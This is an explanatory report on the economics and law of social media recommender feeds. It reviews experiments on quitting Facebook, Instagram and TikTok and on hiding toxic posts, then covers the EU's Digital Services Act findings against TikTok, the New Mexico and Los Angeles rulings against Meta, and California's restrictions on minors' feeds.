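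After a month off Facebook, participants still wanted a median of about $86 to stay off for another. The fall from $100 suggests the first figure overstated Facebook's value to them, but $86 is a lot to ask for giving up something that was making them slightly less happy. Sunstein offers several explanations. People may have started from their earlier answer and adjusted it too little, or not noticed that they were slightly happier without Facebook. They may also value things that don't make them happier, such as following the news or keeping up with relatives. If so, mood is an incomplete measure of welfare, and the $86 may partly reflect Facebook's real value to them.

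A much larger experiment took place before the 2020 election, as part of the same project with Meta that tested chronological feeds. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, offered a random 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay off one of the platforms for six weeks. The rest got $25 for staying off for the first week only, so the experiment measures the effect of five extra weeks. Participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into one index:

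| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in emotional state, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Reduction in use of the platform's app | 37 minutes a day | 20 minutes a day |
| Reduction in use of all phone apps | 9 minutes a day | No detectable change |

These effects are small. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, they are equivalent to 3.8 per cent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook improved it by about 22 per cent as much, and leaving Instagram by about 15 per cent as much. The Instagram result was also not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested.

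Participants moved about three-quarters of their Facebook time and all of their Instagram time to other phone apps, including TikTok and YouTube. The experiment therefore compares Facebook and Instagram with their substitutes, and provides little evidence about what would happen if people spent that time off their phones.

The average may hide larger effects on some users. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.11 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people invited completed the experiment, and all participants had agreed to leave for $25 a week. People who valued the platforms most would have refused, and might have felt worse without them.

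### Worth using, but worse than nothing

In these experiments, each person left while almost everyone they knew stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked what people would want if others left too. They surveyed US college students in 2023, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users in the final samples, and asked them to value four weeks without the app in three situations:

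| Situation | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| Researchers have also asked the other participating students at her university to leave, for payment | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| The student decides whether all participants leave, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first row, the usual measure of consumer surplus, suggests that both apps make their users much better off. The last row suggests the opposite. About 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave.

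The two answers are consistent if being left out is costly. Take a university where nobody uses TikTok as the starting point, and call its value to a student zero. The average user would pay $24 to get there from the present situation, so the present situation is worth −$24 to her. Leaving alone would make her another $55 worse off, so being the only one without TikTok is worth −$24 − $55 = −$79:

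| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the university uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −$79 | −$53 |

When the other students are on TikTok, a student is better off joining them, because she loses $24 by joining and $79 by staying off. But every student faces the same choice, so they all end up $24 worse off than if the app did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. It can arise even if nobody misjudges the app or lacks self-control.

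The average TikTok user wanted $39 to give up the app even when researchers had asked other users to leave as well. Users might therefore vote for everyone to quit and then be tempted to go back.

The trap also lets a company make users more reluctant to leave without making them better off. Suppose a new feature does nothing for users but lowers the value of being left out from −$79 to −$89. A student would then want $65 to leave instead of $55. A later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), argues that this strengthens the case for regulating features that mainly penalise people who stay away.

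People who did not use the apps also seemed worse off because of them. On average, non-users would pay $65 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram, although the Instagram figure comes from only 25 students.

### How far to trust the students' answers

The researchers said they would run a mass deactivation only if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university, and they never reached that target. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of reaching it at 45 per cent on average. Even then, one randomly chosen student would have made the decision, so an answer was very unlikely to cost anyone money. Someone who dislikes TikTok could express that by promising $100 she would probably never have to pay. One piece of evidence against this concern is that students who thought the mass deactivation more likely did not value the apps more favourably.

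The questions also used different scales. Students could give a negative value as low as −$200 when deciding for everyone, but not when leaving on their own, since anyone can leave an app for free. Bursztyn and colleagues checked whether this could explain the gap by assuming that every student who wanted no payment to leave on their own valued the app at −$210. The average value for leaving on their own was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

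People may also have answered this way because they dislike technology companies or other people's phone habits. The researchers therefore asked users of map apps the same questions, since people who don't use those apps should miss out on less. Those users also valued the apps less when deciding for everyone, so a general dislike or the wording of the questions may explain some of the drop. But the drop was significantly smaller than for Instagram, and on average people still wanted map apps to exist.

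The students' reasons for using the apps support the idea of a trap, more clearly for Instagram than for TikTok. Among users who would prefer a world without the app, 76 per cent of the Instagram group and 40 per cent of the TikTok group mentioned fear of missing out as a reason for using it. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction. Self-control problems alone would not explain the gap between the answers, because someone who wanted help to quit should have been willing to quit on their own for very little money.

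When asked a simpler question, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without the app, although 60 per cent would pay to remove it from their university for a month. Among Instagram users, 57 per cent preferred a world without the app and 46 per cent would pay to remove it. Some TikTok users may want a break from the app without wanting it gone permanently.

The amounts are also unlikely to hold for users in general. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users who started the surveys were willing to join the deactivation study. Among Instagram users, 39 per cent of those who declined preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed to join. The study is good evidence that many students feel trapped, but −$24 is too uncertain to multiply by the number of people on TikTok.

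### Hiding toxic posts

Two experiments suggest that removing the worst posts from social media has drawbacks for both companies and users, though it might seem a way to reduce harm while keeping the benefits.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, measured the cost to companies of hiding toxic text. Their browser extension hid it on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks for a random group of their 742 participants. "Toxic" meant rude or disrespectful enough that about three in ten people would object. The filter reduced time on Facebook by 9 per cent and the number of advertisements seen there by 27 per cent, or 2.3 a day. At the US price of $6.72 per thousand advertisements, Facebook lost about 65 cents per user over the six weeks. The filter also made participants' own posts and comments less toxic, by 30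 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter, which benefits their readers.

The fall in use does not mean that people valued their feeds less. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were more likely to open the comments, and some evidence suggested that they wanted more money to read hateful posts again. Toxic posts can therefore hold people's attention while making them worse off, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of engagement and welfare.

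In a later experiment, run in 2024 and 2025, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a similar filter on Facebook, X and Reddit, with a more surprising result. Among the 664 people who completed the survey after six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse in the group with the filter, with a margin of error of about 0.10. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. The researchers converted the lost quality of life into money using participants' incomes, and put the cost at about $158 per person.

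The researchers think the filter worsened people's symptoms by cutting them off from what their friends and political allies were arguing about. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and other ordinary users. People who mainly used Reddit, which is organised around topics, were barely affected. Disruption to the feed does not seem to explain the harm, because some people in the comparison group had a similar amount of content hidden at random and their symptoms did not get worse.

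This is one fairly small study of desktop users, and more than half of those who enrolled were not in the final analysis. Dropping out was unrelated to the filter, which makes bias less likely. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being from their alternative rankings, one of which moved insults lower in the feed without hiding them. Hiding a friend's angry post may be worse for the reader than making it less prominent. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or filtering friends' posts less strictly than those of influencers and institutions.

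Even if the result holds up, it would not settle whether platforms should filter toxic posts, because the $158 covers only the people whose feeds changed. It leaves out the benefit to people who would otherwise be targets of abuse, and the researchers cite evidence that reducing hateful content online can reduce hate crimes offline.

### Valuing the recommender itself

Someone who leaves Instagram loses her friends' photographs, event invitations and messages as well as its recommendations. The deactivation experiments and the students' valuations therefore measure the effects and value of whole services. They can't show whether a different ranking would remove the harm, or how much of the $55 students asked for to give up TikTok was for its personalised feed. The toxicity filters were a narrower change, since they removed only one kind of post, but they left each platform's ranking system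 in place.

Experiments that replace a personalised feed with a chronological or less personalised one come closer to isolating the recommender's effect, but they do not estimate the monetary value of the change.

Researchers could estimate the recommender's value by asking a user how much payment she would want to have personalisation switched off for four weeks while she kept the app. If she wanted $55 to give up TikTok and $20 to give up personalisation, the recommender would account for a little over a third of the app's value to her. They could then ask how much she would want if personalisation were switched off for everyone at her university. If she wanted much less, part of the recommender's apparent value would come from not wanting to miss what it was showing her friends.

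## How courts and regulators weigh benefits and harms

Judges and regulators mostly ask whether a company has broken a legal duty, and seldom add up a feed's benefits and harms as economists do. The benefits to users rarely determine whether the company broke a duty, but they matter more afterwards, when the judge or regulator decides how much the company has to change.

### What European law requires of a feed

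The European Union regulates feeds mainly through the Digital Services Act. Some of its rules cover most online platforms, while the strictest apply only to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Three articles, which Fabbri (2026), in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, examines, concern what users see and can control:

- Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.
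- Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria behind their recommendations, and any options users have for changing them.
- Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour.

Article 27 does not require a platform to publish the weights it uses to rank posts, so a user could learn that replies and likes both count but not how much more a reply counts.

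Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, including risks to minors and to mental well-being, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute. Platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. They carry out the assessments themselves, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, reviews them.

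TikTok's 2025 report shows the weakness of this arrangement. Isola (2026) reports in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok gave one rating to a broad category that included overuse, social comparison and repeated exposure to similar videos. It rated the risk "medium-high" before its safeguards and "medium" after them. Its main safeguard against repetition is "dispersion", which spaces out similar videos that are harmless on their own but may cause problems when seen repeatedly. TikTok supported the lower rating partly with figures on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed, but those figures can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that the rules allow.

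### The Commission's findings against TikTok

In February 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the features at issue as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considers TikTok's time limits too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding of parents' time and skill.

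The Commission based these findings on TikTok's internal data and risk reports, published research, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll after a time, introduce effective breaks (including at night) and change its recommender. The evidence for these remedies is uneven. People do override time limits easily, but users' sense of control barely changed when researchers interrupted TikTok's scrolling with a "load more" button.

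In July the Commission issued further preliminary findings against TikTok, on the protection of minors. A third set, in November, concerned the recommender itself. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok shows. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, this can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials call this the "rabbit hole" effect. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that they chose to study videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Hundreds of "what I eat in a day" videos in a row might do harm even though a single one may not.

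Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. An independent audit of TikTok also found that the effect of this feedback faded. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how typical the 20,000 videos were.

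It mainly wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time. This should help people who watch videos they would rather not see, but it would do less for someone with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos.

TikTok may already have better evidence on dispersion than the Commission has published. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg and described by Martin, TikTok made design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10 per cent of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. One death cannot establish what the feed caused. But if TikTok chose the control group at random, comparing it with other users could show how much the changes reduced repetition, and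 perhaps whether they affected well-being.

TikTok has rejected the February and November findings. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) quotes the company as calling the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". The findings are preliminary, so TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the final decision goes against TikTok, the Commission could fine it up to 6 per cent of its global annual revenue.

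The Commission has to show that TikTok assessed a risk badly or did too little about it, but doesn't have to prove that TikTok made any particular person ill. Benefits to users matter because measures must be proportionate, so TikTok can argue that a change would do users more harm than good. Neither the February nor the November announcement includes an estimate of what users would lose if the feed became less personalized.

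New laws may make such cases easier. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would stop platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement. Isola expects a forthcoming Digital Fairness Act to give consumers effective ways to switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

### Does the AI Act's ban on manipulation reach feeds?

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A regulator also has to show that the technique

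- appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision,
- leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and
- causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A similar ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It too applies only where a system distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm.

These bans do not exempt feeds, and a ranking model that learns from data counts as AI under the Act. A feed that kept showing dieting videos to an anxious teenager could therefore fall under the bans, even if the company did not aim to distort her behaviour, because the Act also covers techniques that have this effect. But a regulator would have to show that ranking by predicted viewing is a manipulative technique and not ordinary personalisation, and according to the Act's preamble, common, lawful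 commercial practices are not manipulative in themselves.

The European Parliament proposed treating the recommenders of very large social platforms as "high-risk" AI, which would have required measures such as testing and documentation. The final AI Act left this out, and Fabbri asks whether that was a missed opportunity. The Commission brought its TikTok cases under the Digital Services Act, which lets it act on a poorly managed risk without proving manipulation.

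### The Los Angeles verdict

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Digital Services Act, so the main cases come from individual users and state governments. These plaintiffs must overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment, which protects speech, including some decisions about which speech to publish.

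Plaintiffs have got past Section 230 by suing over the apps' design instead of users' posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive products that harmed a young woman. It awarded $6 million in total, according to Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), an opinion piece that opposes the verdict. The judge had let the case go to trial because the claims concerned "product design and other non-speech issues". In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026).

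The jurors had to decide whether the companies' designs had harmed one person, not whether the apps did more good than harm across all their users. Because juries don't explain their answers, the verdict is also weak evidence in the scientific dispute over addiction.

### What New Mexico had to prove

New Mexico's case against Meta produced a much fuller record. In the first phase, a jury found that Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms. The jury counted 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The number of violations was meant to reflect how many people under 18 had used the platforms because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been.

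In the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) concludes that it had. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, and Biedscheid accepted the comparison. In that comparison, the platforms were the factory, the posts and advertisements were its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation were the pollution. The harm was public because it spread to schools, hospitals and the police.

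Some of the evidence came from Meta's own files. A 2020 presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. One from 2022 reported that 18.3 per cent of teenagers who used Instagram weekly showed behaviours associated with problematic use. Another, from 2023, described the ranking of teenagers' feeds as "especially driven by engagement terms". These documents are good evidence of what Meta knew and aimed for, but not of how many people became ill as a result.

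The exploitation findings rest instead on recommendations of accounts. An internal test in 2019 found that 26 per cent of the accounts Instagram recommended to suspected groomers belonged to teenagers. The system was matching people by interest, as its designers intended, and could not treat this interest differently unless someone built a way to do so. The causal chain is much shorter than for depression, because the recommendation itself introduced the adult to the child.

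### Was the harm to mental health proved?

On mental health, the state relied heavily on Zachary Ward, an expert in health and computational decision science, who analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students. Ward estimated that one in ten people aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. Among those with symptoms of depression, the share was 26 per cent.

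The usual formula for such a share is

F = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

where p is the proportion of people exposed and R is how many times as common the condition is among them because of the exposure. If half of all teenagers are heavy users and heavy use makes depression 1.5 times as common, F is 0.25/1.25, or 20 per cent. But suppose half of the extra depression among heavy users was there first and led them to their phones. R is then only 1.25, and F falls to 11 per cent. Ward adjusted for other causes that the survey had recorded, which still leaves those it had not.

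The experiments in which people left Facebook or Instagram suggest smaller effects than Ward estimated. If 30 per cent of teenagers have symptoms of depression and symptom scores follow a bell curve, scores would have to improve by an average of about 0.24 standard deviations to remove 26 per cent of cases. Adults improved by 0.06 standard deviations after leaving Facebook and 0.04 after leaving Instagram. An improvement of 0.05 would remove only about 6 per cent of cases. The comparison is rough, because those adults left one platform for a few weeks and largely moved to other apps, while Ward estimated the effect of all social media on teenagers. Still, a court that had to name an exact percentage would have had little reason to trust Ward's estimate of 26 per cent.

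Three experts for Meta testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Judge Biedscheid thought their approach was too restrictive because it left out much of the evidence, including what doctors and teachers had seen. Under New Mexico law, a cause need not be the only or nearest explanation for a harm, as long as it is a significant link to it. He added that, even without the percentages, he would conclude that Meta's practices would very probably increase anxiety, depression and sleep loss.

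That answers the objection as a matter of law. A judge has to rule on the evidence available and can't wait for better studies, as scientists can. But the answer doesn't clarify how large the harm is, or separate the effect of the ranking from that of notifications, like counts or bullying by classmates. Meta's share of the harm is also unclear, since American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more. Biedscheid relied on school officials who named Instagram as their biggest problem, and reduced the payment to reflect other companies' part in the harm.

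### What the judge ordered and what he refused

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year plan, but Biedscheid cut it to five years because a longer plan would have paid for harms that do not yet exist.

He also found that Meta's platforms are valuable to many New Mexicans. They connect friends and families, give members of marginalised groups a community they may lack offline, carry news and educational material, and help small businesses reach customers. Because of these benefits, he limited the remedy to measures that would reduce the nuisance without making the platforms unworkable or uncompetitive. He did not put a figure on the benefits or subtract them from the harm.

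| Feature | What Meta has to do for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Push notifications | Stop them from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, except for messages from contacts and urgent alerts |
| Like counts | Hide them unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Total time | Cap it at 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram |
| Recommended contacts | Never recommend a minor's account to an adult who isn't already connected to it |
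| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change |
| Ranking of posts | No change |

The time cap is loose, at about three hours a day. It would mostly affect very heavy users, such as the top 1 per cent of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users, who spend at least 4 hours and 50 minutes a day on the site.

The last two rows matter most for recommender systems. Biedscheid agreed that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations help cause problematic use, but he declined to restrict them for two main reasons. Restricting only Meta could damage it and send teenagers to competitors, which use the same features and were not part of the case. The features also determine how posts appear, so an order to change them might violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also found the state's requests about the algorithm vague, with no objective standard for compliance.

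The state's expert on algorithms, Arvind Narayanan, had made a more specific proposal, testifying that Meta could ask users more often what they value and measure that value over longer periods. The judge could still have found this hard to turn into an order, because someone would have to decide how often to ask and how much the answers should count.

Meta said it would appeal, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the judgment "historic" but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do to protect children online (KANW, 2026).

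### Is ranking a form of speech?

California's legislature has imposed restrictions that the New Mexico judge would not. Its law SB 976 bars platforms from showing minors a feed personalised from their past behaviour unless a parent consents, and limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block key parts of the law while they challenged it, and on 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused.

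The companies had to show that they would probably win. Stanciuc (2026), in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, explains that they relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that protects platforms' choices about which content to allow. They argued that choosing what goes into a teenager's feed is the same kind of editorial decision. Davila disagreed. He reasoned that a platform expresses a value when it bans posts about self-harm, but not when it shows cat videos because a model predicts the user will watch them. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of the user's inferred interests.

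The forecasts in a ranking formula can fairly be described as reflecting users' interests, but the weights less so. When Twitter gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, it was choosing which behaviour to reward, not reflecting any user's interests. Platforms could call that choice an editorial judgement. But Davila's reasoning suggests that a decision to reward whatever keeps people active expresses no view about the posts themselves. That argument would be weaker against a platform that deliberately favoured trustworthy news or constructive discussion, so the law may protect some rankings and not others.

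The ruling came early in the case, and the companies could still win. Davila also didn't have to add up the benefits of personalised feeds. California's law leaves that judgement to parents, who can consent to one if they think their child is better off with it.

American judges disagree about whether a platform's ranking is expression. In the New Mexico order, Biedscheid cites a 2024 appeals court decision, *Anderson v. TikTok*, which treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own "expressive activity". On that view Section 230 does not protect them, because it covers only other people's content. Davila, however, held that a personalised feed is not expressive, so the First Amendment does not protect it. Both rulings went against the platforms. The two positions are compatible if a ranking is the company's own conduct but carries no message, though the *Anderson* court did not describe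 it that way.

### Can design be separated from content?

Techdirt's Mike Masnick argues that the design theory "falls apart completely". He reasons that an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations would hook nobody if it showed only videos of paint drying, so the harm must come from the posts, which Section 230 covers. The legal scholar Eric Goldman, whom Masnick quotes, calls the line between design and publishing decisions illusory, because a platform's design consists largely of choices about how to present other people's content. Every search engine and forum makes such choices, even if it only lists posts newest first, so small sites could face the same suits.

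Design still affects how much people watch, even though the thought experiment shows that it is not enough to hook them. When researchers turned off autoplay for Netflix viewers, who still had the same catalogue, viewing fell by 21 minutes a day. A court could hold a company responsible for the extra viewing without blaming it for any programme. The New Mexico Department of Justice took this approach when it sued Meta over how it designed and maintained its products, rather than as a publisher.

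Goldman's point is harder to answer for ranking than for notifications. Silencing notifications overnight leaves the same posts available in the morning, whereas changing the ranking changes which posts people see. Biedscheid in effect treated the distinction as a matter of degree, restricting the features furthest from the content and leaving the closest ones alone. But he had also relied on those closest features in finding Meta liable, so the company has to help pay for harms from a ranking that he thought he probably could not order it to change. Critics can fairly say that this pressures Meta to alter its ranking anyway. In the order's defence, he also based liability on inadequate warnings and on contacts between adults and children.

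European law avoids much of this problem. The Commission can criticise a sequence of videos without treating any of them as unlawful. The heaviest duties fall only on very large platforms, so a small forum that lists posts newest first does not have to assess the systemic risks of doing so.

### Do people choose the unprofiled feed?

If most Europeans switched to the unprofiled feed when offered it, that would be strong evidence that profiling does not serve them. The platforms have published little evidence of how many do. Isola notes that, in its risk report, TikTok measures its user tools by how many people adopt them rather than whether they work.

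A low figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because of how platforms have offered the choice. In 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, complaining that the unprofiled option on Facebook and Instagram was hard to find and that the apps went back to the profiled feed when users reopened them or moved between sections. In October the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and the choice lasting. Fabbri describes the case as the first in which a court applied the Act's rules on users' control of recommendations. Until then, users who wanted an unprofiled feed had to keep selecting it, and those who gave up would have been counted with those who preferred the profiled one.

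As a rough comparison, about 24 per cent of the active American X users recruited for the experiment on political opinions had been using the chronological feed. That is a substantial minority, but these users had joined a paid study, and a chronological feed of accounts they had chosen to follow is more appealing than some unprofiled feeds, such as TikTok's, which shows videos popular locally and around the world. In another study, people given a less personalised TikTok feed felt more in control but enjoyed it less, so some who try the unprofiled version will probably return to the personalised one for good reasons.

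Defaults also affect which feed people use. Suppose 5 per cent of people choose the unprofiled feed when they have to switch it on, and 60 per cent keep it when they have to switch it off. At least 55 per cent would be accepting whichever default the platform set, so neither figure alone would measure what people prefer. European law allows profiling to be the default for adults, while California's makes the unprofiled feed the default for minors. If California's rule takes effect, it will show how many families ask for personalisation back, but because a parent must consent, the number will not reflect only what teenagers want.
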